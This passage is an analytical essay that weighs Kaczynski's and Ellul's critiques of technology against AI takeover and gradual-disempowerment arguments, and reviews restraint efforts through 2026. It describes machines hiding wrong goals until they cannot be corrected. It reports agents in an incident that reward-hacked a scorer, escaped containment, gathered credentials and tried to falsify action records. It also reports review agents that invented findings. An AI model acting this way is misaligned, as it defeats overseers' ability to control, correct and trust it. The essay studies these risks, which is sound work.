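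## Whether the danger lies in technology as a whole or in particular machines

Kaczynski wanted to end the whole industrial system, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop one kind of machine. They disagree about what takes control away from people. Ellul and Kaczynski blamed the system of methods and organizations, regardless of any machine's goals. Even a perfectly obedient computer would help an office do more with fewer people, and the office would soon depend on it. Most AI safety researchers fear a machine with the wrong goals, a fault that better engineering might correct. But some now also argue that people could lose control to machines without that fault.

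### How a misaligned takeover would happen

Developers train a modern AI model by setting it tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behavior more likely, rather than by writing goals into it. But different goals can earn the same score. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that had learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Its training scores couldn't have shown whether it had learned to find the coin or to go right.

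A capable machine with the wrong goal might seek power even if it did not hate people or fear death. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. For example, a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off.

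If the machine also understood that its developers would correct it, it would have a reason to behave well until they no longer could. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of good goals. To succeed, the machine would also need enough ability, or enough copies of itself, to defeat the people who tried to stop it.

Each step is uncertain. The argument applies best to machines with ambitious, long-term goals, because a machine whose only goal is to finish a short task has little use for a power station. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split a similar argument into six steps, gave each a probability, and calculated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10%.

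Alignment would stop this process at the beginning, though Leo XIV would still ask who had chosen the machine's goals.

### How people could lose control gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control permanently without any machine trying to take it. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions have always needed human work. An institution that harmed people too badly would eventually fail, but AI could remove that limit by doing the work instead.

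In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output goes to paying workers. Businesses need customers with money, and most people get their money by working. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left other tasks for people to move to. A machine that could do nearly all mental work would leave far fewer, and a firm that insisted on human staff would lose customers to one that didn't.

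People might still live comfortably. If an economy grows from 100 units to 1,400 while human spending doubles from 70 to 140, people are twice as rich, but their share of spending falls from 70% to 10%, so they have much less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford necessities, for example because machines have outbid them for land and energy.

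Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them, but such an ideology could outlast them if machines wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated. Kulveit and colleagues give a mostly harmless early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

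Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI with one funded by oil, which can listen less to its people because it needs less from them. But Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, so strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. Norwegians still pay taxes and staff their government, though, which they might not do in a fully automated state.

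A government could protect people's spending power by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. The researchers therefore doubt that one institution can safely make up for the failure of another. They suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenues and improving democratic processes. They say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

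Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to these scenarios much as historians objected to Ellul's account of technique. He says they assume that harms will reinforce one another and society will slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects conflict, perhaps before the most powerful machines exist, because people will react to what they believe is coming.

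Jedlička is right that resistance deserves more attention, and the campaigns against data centers show it has already begun. Kulveit and colleagues consider it, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Neither side shows whether resistance would be stronger than this influence, or whether people would resist before their labour lost its bargaining power.

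### The resemblance to Kaczynski

*Gradual Disempowerment* is similar to paragraph 173 of the manifesto, in which people drift into dependence on machines because machines make better decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Kaczynski, Ellul or Joy. They draw on Bostrom, Alexander and Hendrycks, among others, and quote a 2024 article on competition between states, in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Ellul had said much the same about technique 70 years earlier.

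In both accounts, each step looks sensible. Kaczynski wrote that the public would resist technological control of human behaviour if it came all at once, but not if it came through "a long sequence of small advances" (159). However, his paragraph on machine decisions assumes that problems will become too complex for people to solve. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even over decisions they understood, because institutions would no longer need their cooperation.

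This is closer to Kaczynski's scenario of a tiny elite that has no use for anyone else's labour (174), except that Kulveit and colleagues think the elite might lose control too. They also think people can still intervene, whereas Kaczynski ruled out reform from the start (2).

| Question | Ellul and Kaczynski | Misaligned takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What takes control away? | Efficient methods and large organizations that people can't do without | A machine that pursues unintended goals and defeats the people who try to stop it | Competition between institutions that no longer need human work |
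| Does it require a hostile AI? | No, or even any AI | It requires an AI whose goals conflict with ours, but not one that hates us | No |
| Would alignment solve it? | No | Yes, if it worked for every sufficiently powerful machine | No |
| What is the remedy? | Kaczynski wanted to end the industrial system; Ellul offered no programme | Solve alignment before building such a machine | Limit what AI may decide, strengthen human influence, and learn how to keep whole institutions serving people |

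These dangers can combine. A machine with the wrong goals would have much less to overcome if people could no longer run their own power grids and armies.

### An agency that hands over its decisions

Imagine a government agency that decides 1,000 applications for disability benefits a month. Its staff get 50 wrong. An AI would get only 20 wrong, so using it would spare 30 people a month from a mistake.

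At first the staff check every decision. If each answer is yes or no, and the staff's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree about 68 cases a month, and the AI will be right in 49 of them. A manager could reasonably conclude that the checkers mostly cause delay. The agency stops checking, then stops training new staff, and the experienced ones retire. After ten years, nobody there can decide a difficult case or tell whether the AI has decided it well.

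Kaczynski would expect the dependence to spread whatever the AI's goals were. Hospitals and courts would adapt their systems to the agency's speed, and the rules would become too complicated for a person to apply. A law that restored human decisions would add at least 30 mistakes a month, so politicians would soon drop it.

Someone who fears a takeover would want to know what the AI had learned in training. If it had learned to decide cases correctly, the only thing to fear would be the 20 or so mistakes it would go on making each month. But if it had learned to make decisions that checkers approve, nothing would keep its decisions correct once the checkers had gone. A more capable machine might also use its access to other government computers to make itself harder to remove.

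Kulveit and colleagues would worry even if the reported number of mistakes stayed at 20, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. A government that needed neither the applicants' work nor their taxes would have less reason to decide in their favour. It could tell the AI to apply stricter rules, and the AI would obey. In the past, officials who thought such rules were cruel might have protested or quietly made exceptions.

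The agency could prevent part of this at a modest cost by keeping enough trained staff to decide 100 of the 1,000 cases each month without seeing the AI's answers. They would normally disagree with the AI in about seven cases. If the AI's error rate rose from 2% to 8%, they would disagree in about 12, and the agency would probably notice within a few months. These staff could also train others.

An agency under ordinary management will therefore probably lose the ability to check, but it can avoid this unless competition puts agencies that bear even this small expense at a disadvantage, as Kaczynski's argument about self-propagating systems would suggest. But the sample wouldn't reveal a change in what counts as a mistake, because the staff would be applying the new rules too.

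### Evidence that people are handing over work and judgement

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using its AI model, Claude, in about 60% of their work. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude. Some worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise it.

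These figures are old for a fast-moving field, and the shares have probably grown. They also come from companies that sell the tools. More fundamentally, the share of code an AI writes doesn't measure who is in control. A programmer who decides what to build and rejects bad code is still in charge, even if she types none of the code herself. To show that the company was becoming like the agency, someone would have to test whether its staff could still find the AI's mistakes or do the work without it.

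A study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* came closer to testing this. It examined four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22% in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. But if doctors did lose skill within months, the agency's estimate of ten years was generous.

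Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for harmful reliance on AI, where a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over a decision that should reflect their own values.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. People showed signs of having actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. The potential for all these problems appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle when moderate cases are included, but in less than 1% of those about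 software.

The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since someone who regrets a decision may never go back and tell the chatbot. The researchers' check on the AI's ratings was also lenient. More than 95% of the AI's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

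The low rates are not strong evidence against Kaczynski's prediction that people would rely on machines because doing so made them better off. Sharma and colleagues looked for people who relied on an AI and were worse off, and they deliberately did not count deference or lost skill as harmful in itself. The harm rate could have been zero even if everyone in the study had handed over every decision, provided the advice was excellent.

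Another of their results fits his argument better. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to conversations in general, so people may not object to losing influence while it is happening. The proportion of these conversations among all rated conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the AI, the users or the kinds of conversations users chose to rate had changed.

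### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer. OpenAI was testing how well these agents could exploit security flaws, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

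Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices before reporting on the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

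Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete by the permitted method. They looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions online. In either case, the agents were *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. OpenAI found that earlier training had reinforced similar cheating and thought this might have contributed to the attack.

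The agents' behavior in the incident supports two steps of the takeover argument, and it did not require a human to want it. The agents tried to get a passing score by means their instructions prohibited, and some began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions.

But neither report shows that the agents wanted power for its own sake or had a lasting plan to control people. Some refused to join the attack. The ones that continued gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to defeat. An AI can do serious damage for a trivial reason, but a takeover would require much more ability and a goal that extended well beyond the test.

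OpenAI also ran the test without many of its usual safeguards. It says that the agents' tendency to break into computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they have ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and supporting software. If this is right, engineering can greatly reduce the danger, although the estimate comes from the company responsible. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If one run in 1,000 went wrong before, ten in every million still would.

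A follower of Kaczynski would pay more attention to the company than to the agents. OpenAI's staff had noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had applied it to these tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

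These failures show that a large organization can lose control of what it builds, but not that this is inevitable. Afterwards, OpenAI required monitoring for this type of work and paused some of its training. A critic of the whole system would have to show that such reforms lose their effect over time or that competition keeps companies from adopting them.

The investigation is also evidence of people's dependence on AI. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them too long for people to read in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, but they missed data, invented differences between two datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues said they had to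 rely substantially on this work and couldn't rule out that some of it was dishonest.

Kaczynski expected people to hand over decisions once machines made better decisions than they did. These investigators relied on machines whose judgement they considered worse than a human researcher's, because they had far too much material to read themselves. People can therefore lose the ability to check machines sooner than Kaczynski suggested. But the investigators could still recognize many of the errors, and could have checked more of the work with more time.

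### Findings that would support each account

The takeover argument would be much stronger if researchers found a model that pursued the same unintended goal across many tasks, with normal safeguards in place, and hid that goal whenever someone was watching. It would be weaker if researchers learned to identify a model's goals reliably and kept finding the intended ones as models became more capable.

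Evidence for gradual disempowerment would have to come from places where AI does what its owners ask. Researchers could compare regions or industries that automated at different speeds and see whether people lost political influence as their wages became less important. If ordinary people continued to change government policy after most had stopped earning wages, Kulveit and colleagues would be wrong about a central point.

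Kaczynski's stronger claim, that reform can't preserve human control, would gain support if institutions kept abandoning human skills even when those skills were easy to maintain. Aviation is evidence against him. Autopilots have done much of the flying for decades, but regulators still make airline pilots practise for emergencies in simulators. In 2013, the American regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in manual handling errors.

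Training requirements apply to every airline, so no airline gains an advantage by letting its pilots' flying skills decline. A crash can make that decline obvious to everyone, but a benefits agency could wrongly refuse people for years before anybody outside it noticed.

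## Whether a society can slow or refuse a technology

Aviation regulators can make every airline train its pilots because no airline can fly without their permission, but nobody has that authority over every company and government that might build a powerful AI. Kaczynski thought reform would fail even with such an authority, because he believed any gains from reform would not last. Kurzweil thought that only a worldwide tyranny could make people give up a broad field of technology. Francis, Leo XIV and most AI safety advocates believe that free societies can restrain a technology if they choose to. Some technologists agree that societies can do this but think they shouldn't. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths, and he called it "a form of murder" to let people die whom AI could have saved had it been built.

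### Five attempts at restraint

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new toxins or genes from cancer viruses might escape. Scientists appear to have complied. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous work. The American government issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experiments went on without causing harm. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of them relied on public money. Nobody had to give up the technology, since the biologists expected to resume the experiments.

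Restraint on cloning people has lasted much longer. Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, and dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. The law explains only part of this, since the United States has no federal ban. Cloning also fails often. Chinese researchers who cloned macaques in 2018 placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and obtained two healthy infants. Free countries did refuse this technology, but they gave up little by doing so, because most people who want a child have better options and no army or industry would gain much from clones.

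The Biological Weapons Convention required states to give up more and provided for no inspections. After the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, it secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years outsiders couldn't prove otherwise. A defector revealed the scale of the programme in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped lead the programme, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had destroyed its stocks, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones.

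The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the agreement to protect the ozone layer, survived cheating because outsiders noticed it. Every member of the United Nations has joined the agreement, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Kaczynski attributed this success to the availability of substitutes, and he was partly right, but scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, who had broken the rule for profit, and emissions soon fell.

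Amish communities in North America have refused technologies for more than a century. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, considers whether a device would weaken the community when deciding if members may use it. Many districts forbid members to own cars but let them ride in other people's. Many keep telephones out of the home but allow a shared one in a shed outside. The Amish now number about 400,000, roughly twice as many as twenty years ago, because they have large families and most of their children join the church.

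Kaczynski argued that optional technologies become compulsory. The Amish are evidence that a group can resist this if its members share the disadvantages of going without. However, they still hire drivers, use modern hospitals, and depend on an army they refuse to join. They also control only their own use of technology, and a superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger people who had never owned a computer as much as anyone else.

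| Case | How long it held | Few producers? | Visible violations? | Good substitutes? | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | About seven months, followed by safety rules | Yes | Partly, within a small profession | No, but the work soon resumed | Uncertain at the time |
| Human cloning | Nearly thirty years | Yes | Not reliably | Yes, for most would-be parents | Very low |
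| Biological weapons ban | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet violation | No | No | Nuclear weapons, for the few countries that had them | High enough to tempt the Soviet Union |
| Ozone agreement | Since 1989, with some illegal production | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Amish rules | More than a century | Irrelevant, because they limit use | Yes, to neighbours | Yes, such as horses and shared telephones | None |

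Suppose a country would gain 10 units by secretly breaking a limit on a technology and would suffer a penalty of 30 if caught. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. That chance is higher when there are few producers and violations are visible, and the gain is smaller when good substitutes exist. Military value increases the gain, and if the gain exceeds 30, even certain detection won't deter the country unless the penalty rises too.

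### The case for slowing AI

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, applied this kind of history to AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). At the time, many people who feared advanced AI hoped to make it safe but dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. Grace thought they had barely examined the idea. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back, including nuclear power, geoengineering and genetic changes to human beings. Genetically enhanced citizens might make a country more competitive, yet even without a treaty, hardly any country has tried to produce them.

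Grace also questioned whether AI development was an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, the side that builds more weapons gains an advantage. If the first superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, nobody gains by building it first.

Governments and companies act on what they believe, and they disagree about the danger. Suppose a government gains 100 units if it wins the race safely and loses 1,000 if the race ends in catastrophe. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% expects to lose 120 units by racing, while one that puts it at 5% expects to gain 45. The second government will race even if the first is right about the risk. Evidence that persuaded both of the danger could therefore do more to slow the race than a threat of punishment.

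Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, answered the claim about tyranny more directly in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). He argued that regulation has sometimes brought one industry almost to a standstill while the rest of society kept developing. American nuclear power is an example. After the late 1970s, power companies finished many reactors they had already begun but ordered almost no new ones for about three decades, and this required nothing like a police state. The example counts against extending Kurzweil's argument to a ban on a single kind of AI, though it doesn't refute him, since he meant much broader bans.

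These examples also give Andreessen some support. Power companies burned coal where they might have used uranium, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. Grace herself pointed out that from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Societies that can refuse a technology can also refuse one they need. The case for restraint therefore depends on the particular danger, and people have argued that AI, unlike a strep vaccine, might end humanity.

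AI partly meets the conditions in the table. Only a few companies can train *frontier* models, the most capable ones at any time, and they need chips that even fewer companies can make. Violations are harder to detect, because satellite images can reveal a large data center but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Less capable or more specialized AI could substitute for superintelligence in some work, such as designing drugs, but not for a government that wants an advantage in everything.

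Military value is the greatest obstacle to refusing superintelligence. A government that believed superintelligence would let it defeat every rival might expect to escape punishment for building it. Other governments would then have to find and stop the project before it succeeded, whereas the countries that caught illegal CFC-11 production had time to correct it afterwards.

### From a public statement to training pauses

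In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory did. On 22 October 2025, the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

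The signers included two of the most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Others were Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People who disagree about religion, economics and most of politics could therefore agree on this limit. But none of the signers could enforce it, and the statement did not explain how governments would detect a violation.

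Anthropic then weakened its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped that pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Kaczynski's argument about competition would lead one to expect this, even from a company that had made caution part of its identity.

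In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which gave the later debate its name. The break-in at Hugging Face happened the same month. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in August that it had also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all the drivers slow down behind a safety car. He added that, unlike the drivers, the companies had no formal agreement.

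In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued for a more organized slowdown. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might attempt. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of the time about controlling stronger ones.

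Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training altogether. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the part it could carry out alone. In June, Amodei had already asked for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft, which require manufacturers to have planes tested before anyone flies in them.

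Later in September, an OpenAI model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI responded by delaying training of its most powerful models (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

### Governments respond

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further than the companies. In September, they proposed banning superintelligence and pausing the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

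President Trump preferred to leave restraint to the companies. At the end of September, he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A company could therefore abandon its public promise without breaking the law.

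China's president, Xi Jinping, had visited the White House a few days earlier. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to *Under human control* (The Business Times, 2026). They still agreed to set up a safety channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, CBS News, 2026). They also planned what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Its aims included sharing methods for testing advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents (*Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Mint).

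American voters then sought more control over the industry. In the November elections, they passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In one exit poll the firm cites, 56% of voters said these issues had a major or decisive influence on their choice of candidate. Democrats won control of Congress, and some Republicans also support binding rules for frontier models, but Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

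Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On his return, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, though he had earlier insisted that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply.

The most specific result concerned weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. He also said this had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That week, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US,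 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, because a commander who approves every recommendation a machine makes is technically involved.

These talks address misunderstandings, accidents and weapons, and neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become. The chip restrictions might later help enforce such a limit, because inspectors would need, among other things, to track where advanced chips go. For now, the United States uses the restrictions to stay ahead, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that any American plan for inspections had the same purpose.

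### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

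Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. He has a commercial reason to prefer a law, since it would slow his competitors as well. That also makes a law more likely to last than a promise, because no company falls behind if all accept the same restraint, as with the two rivals who both grow at 18%.

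Later that day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", although the company also considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to Lotz, the limits would change over time, and both companies acknowledged that slowing down was a competitive disadvantage.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) used his group's model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure of restraint would delay two milestones.

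| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimated that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because other research continues. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale work had continued and would make up part of the lost time. Lifland's figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

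The delay may still have improved safety. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. If they find better ways to control a model, the benefit could be much greater than three days suggests.

Outsiders can't confirm most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original starting date, and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company had already mentioned the delay to investors in October, in documents for its stock-market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But Anthropic released new models in September and November as usual, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds were also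 due to buy them that day. If investors didn't think the delay would hurt the company, it was only a mild test of Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices.

Some people who want stronger restraint doubt that Anthropic's approach can work. Amodei hopes to set an example that rivals will follow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and so encourages its rivals to race too. In his view, a company in second place could set the same example. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants companies to pause research immediately while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful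 AI first.

### How much the pauses count for

The events of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that competitors always take every advantage they can. Two leading rivals delayed valuable work several times in five months, and one of them did so without being forced to by an accident of its own. Public opposition grew before most people had lost their jobs to AI, which supports Jedlička's view that society would resist. The American president also went from rejecting guardrails to announcing some, though nobody yet knows what they are.

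Kaczynski could accept all this. He never denied that people sometimes slow a technology for a while, but he claimed that such restraint does not last. These pauses lasted only weeks, and the companies chose when to stop and when to start again. Anthropic had also weakened its earlier pledge because of competition, and both governments still intend to win. A six-week delay neither refutes nor confirms Kaczynski's claim, and nobody yet knows whether the new Congress or the talks with China will produce something more durable.

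The older cases are stronger evidence against his claim. The limits on cloning and ozone-damaging chemicals have lasted for decades without requiring the tyranny that Kurzweil feared. But breaking them offered a country little advantage over its rivals. The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale where secret weapons promised a larger advantage and nobody could inspect.

A better test would be an international limit on AI that inspectors could verify and that countries kept even when breaking it would benefit them. For example, the United States and China might cap the number of advanced chips in any training run and let each other's inspectors count them. If one side kept to the cap for ten years despite repeatedly finding that a larger run would give it a clear lead, Kaczynski's followers would have to explain why. If governments kept agreeing to verified limits and leaving them as soon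 as they saw an advantage, his view would look much stronger.

Rival states have given up a weapon together for a time. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of land-based missiles. They destroyed 2,692 of them and let each other's inspectors watch. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. The treaty had lasted 32 years, though inspections ended about 18 years before the withdrawal.

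## Whether life with safe superintelligent machines would still be a loss

Treaties and inspections protect people from machines that might escape control. But Kaczynski, McKibben and Leo XIV would still object to a superintelligence that reliably did what people intended, even if everyone shared the benefits and nobody had to work, go hungry or die of malaria. They disagree about what people would have lost.

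### What each critic thinks people would lose

Kaczynski thinks people would have nothing left to do that mattered. He argues that people need goals that take serious effort. The struggle to survive once supplied those goals, and machines would end it. He writes that leisured, secure aristocrats usually became bored and demoralized, while those who had to fight for their power did not (34). His argument depends on the premise that goals people invent for themselves can't replace survival. If they could, people would be able to live satisfying lives through pursuits such as gardening and amateur astronomy.

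However, Kaczynski's list of real goals includes sex, love and status as well as physical necessities (64). A superintelligence could feed everyone, but it couldn't make a particular person love you without interfering with their mind, and it couldn't give everyone high status. Kaczynski argues that most people don't need to try hard enough at these things to satisfy the power process (62), though people who have been unhappily in love may disagree.

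McKibben fears that human achievement would lose its meaning. He begins *Enough* with a marathon he ran. If engineers had designed a runner's muscles for long distances, she couldn't know how much of her result was her own. He assumes that an achievement belongs to someone only if she worked against limits that nobody designed. But a naturally gifted runner didn't earn her gift either. McKibben has to explain why she deserves credit for a win that came partly from lucky genes but wouldn't if those genes had been chosen.

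Leo XIV thinks limits are part of being a person, because people learn compassion and wisdom through weakness and failure. He also argues that work lets people express themselves and contribute to their community, so a rich society with jobs for only a few would leave many people inactive and without responsibility (154). He accepts technology that relieves suffering as long as people keep their capacity for relationship and love (126). His key premise is that people would lose much of this capacity if they overcame their limits, but it's hard to see why they would lose all of it. Parents love healthy children, and even someone who never aged could lose a friend's trust and have to earn it back.

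### Freedom from hunger and disease

Poverty and disease also take away people's power to direct their lives. UNICEF estimated in 2016 that women and girls spend 200 million hours a day collecting water. This work has a real goal, takes effort and usually succeeds, so it has most of what Kaczynski thinks people need. Yet almost all of them would prefer a tap, which would leave them time to choose other goals.

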